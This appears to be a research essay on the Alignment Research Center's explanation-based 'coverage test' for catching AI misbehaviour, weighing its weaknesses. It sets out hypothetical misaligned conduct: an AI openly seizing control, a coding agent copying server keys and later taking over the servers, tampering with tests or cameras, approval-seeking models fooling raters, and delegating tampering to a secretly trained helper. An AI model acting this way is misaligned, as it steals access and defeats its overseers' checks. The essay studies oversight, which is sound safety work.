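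If an AI seizes control openly, the cameras show what is happening. The predictor forecasts bad readings, so the coverage test has no good-looking result to check. A planner that chose its actions by their forecasts would reject the plan, but a policy that acts without consulting the forecast could go ahead. Matolcsi similarly argues that if losing the diamond would be catastrophic, an AI that knows it is no longer under constant oversight has no need to tamper with the cameras. Supervisors might still stop the AI by reading the forecast in time. They would need an honest predictor and a quick response, but they would not need an explanation of the forecast.

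Harm can also fall outside what anyone measures. Suppose a coding agent copies the keys to the company's servers while writing a working program, then uses them several weeks later to take over the servers. Supervisors could request forecasts much further ahead, but they would have few clean cases to compare them with. Christiano's question about what a thorough investigation would find is more promising here, provided the investigators would recognise the copied keys as theft.

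The result also depends on the AI's motive. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests that reward-seekers might escape human control to cheat without a penalty. Such an AI would expect a high score because it would control whatever records the score, which was never the reason in the clean cases. The test could flag this difference even if everyone could see the takeover. A schemer might no longer care about its score, so there would be no high forecast to examine. Supervisors would then have to rely on the test of the policy, and unnoticed subversion in training can weaken that test.

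Even a correct alarm may not be enough. The Alignment Research Center concedes that people might have no adequate way to provide the supervision needed to retrain the system on the flagged case. Christiano says that even optimists about monitoring typically expect it to fail at some point, when people with only untrusted advice can't recognise malicious behaviour that someone points out to them. They may also be unable to tell whether their AI assistants are reporting real threats or raising false alarms. The coverage test has the same problem, because it identifies a suspicious case without identifying what is wrong with it.

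### When the sensor is a person

A model that seeks approval is harder to catch than one that edits its tests, because people can approve a true answer for reasons that have little to do with its truth. Suppose every answer in the clean cases is true, but the raters checked only one in ten and accepted the rest because they looked convincing. Looking convincing is then the normal reason for approval, and it also explains why raters would approve a convincing false answer. The clean cases therefore need answers that are true and that raters approved because they were true.

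Developers could use only cases in which raters checked every answer. That would help with answers the raters could have checked but didn't. But on a question nobody can check, approval would always come about differently than in the checked cases, so the test would flag true answers along with false ones. Adding a second rater wouldn't solve this, because a persuasive false answer can convince both.

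Changing the target of the test doesn't help if the signal itself is faulty. The model that learned to impersonate its judge shows that such a fault can take over training. It doesn't show that the coverage test would accept the impersonation, but that is a fairly safe inference.

Some detectors assume that bad cases are rare, so they don't need trusted cases. Johnston and colleagues adapted one of these, which they call quantum entropy, although they supplied trusted cases in their own experiments. A detector that relies on rarity might find tampering that a misconfigured server allowed in a few tasks, but it would be much less useful against an error that the raters made every time.

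### Delegation and successor systems

Matolcsi objects that explaining success by an agent's goal hides how the agent succeeds, and this loss of detail can change the result of the test. Suppose a coding agent hires a contractor, and a detailed predictor gives a 70% chance that he fixes the bug, a 25% chance that he edits the tests and a 5% chance that he fails (these numbers are also invented). The predictor therefore gives a 95% chance that the tests will pass. The explanation from the clean cases covers 70 of those 95 percentage points, or about 74% of the forecast, which might be low enough to flag. A cruder predictor has learned only that contractors like this one get the tests to pass 95% of the time. If "a skilled contractor had the job" was already a normal reason for a pass, that explanation covers the whole forecast.

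A test on the policy gives inconsistent answers. An agent that works by habit and has never delegated would need a new mechanism to hire a contractor, whereas a reward-seeker would hire one for the same reason it does everything else.

ARC did have an idea for delegated tampering, but Matolcsi recalls in *david matolcsi's shortform* that he couldn't explain it. When friends asked what happens if the AI builds a robot to tamper with the cameras, he would say that ARC wanted explanations that "carry over through delegated actions", but he couldn't tell them what that meant. He had spent 15 months at ARC, much of it asking Christiano and Xu such questions. Their answers sounded convincing until he went away and thought about them.

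A colleague disagreed with Matolcsi's account, arguing that if Matolcsi had misunderstood anything, it was the finer details, and that his objections arose only several steps into the argument. The colleague took no position on whether the objections were fatal. Matolcsi answered that friends who knew nothing about the research came to these questions within minutes. His failure to understand the idea is weak evidence that it can't work, but a phrase like "carry over" is too vague for supervisors to apply.

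A new AI may have unsafe goals of its own. After returning to ARC in 2026, Christiano said that ARC doesn't promise that successor systems will have safe goals. He compared building a successor to any other challenge that an aligned AI might fail to meet, and said that ARC's agenda is to align systems built in the current paradigm.

This is a fair answer for an AI that does its best and builds a helper it can't vouch for, but it doesn't address an AI that delegates because it expects the helper to cheat. Such an AI is already misaligned, and a test on its own network may miss the tampering because the helper does it.

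If the helper is another AI, supervisors could also apply the coverage test to the helper. But ARC wants to build its explanations while a network trains, so the supervisors would need records of the helper's training, and an AI that had trained its helper in secret would leave no such records. If the helper is a person, there are no weights to explain, so the supervisors would have to inspect the work.
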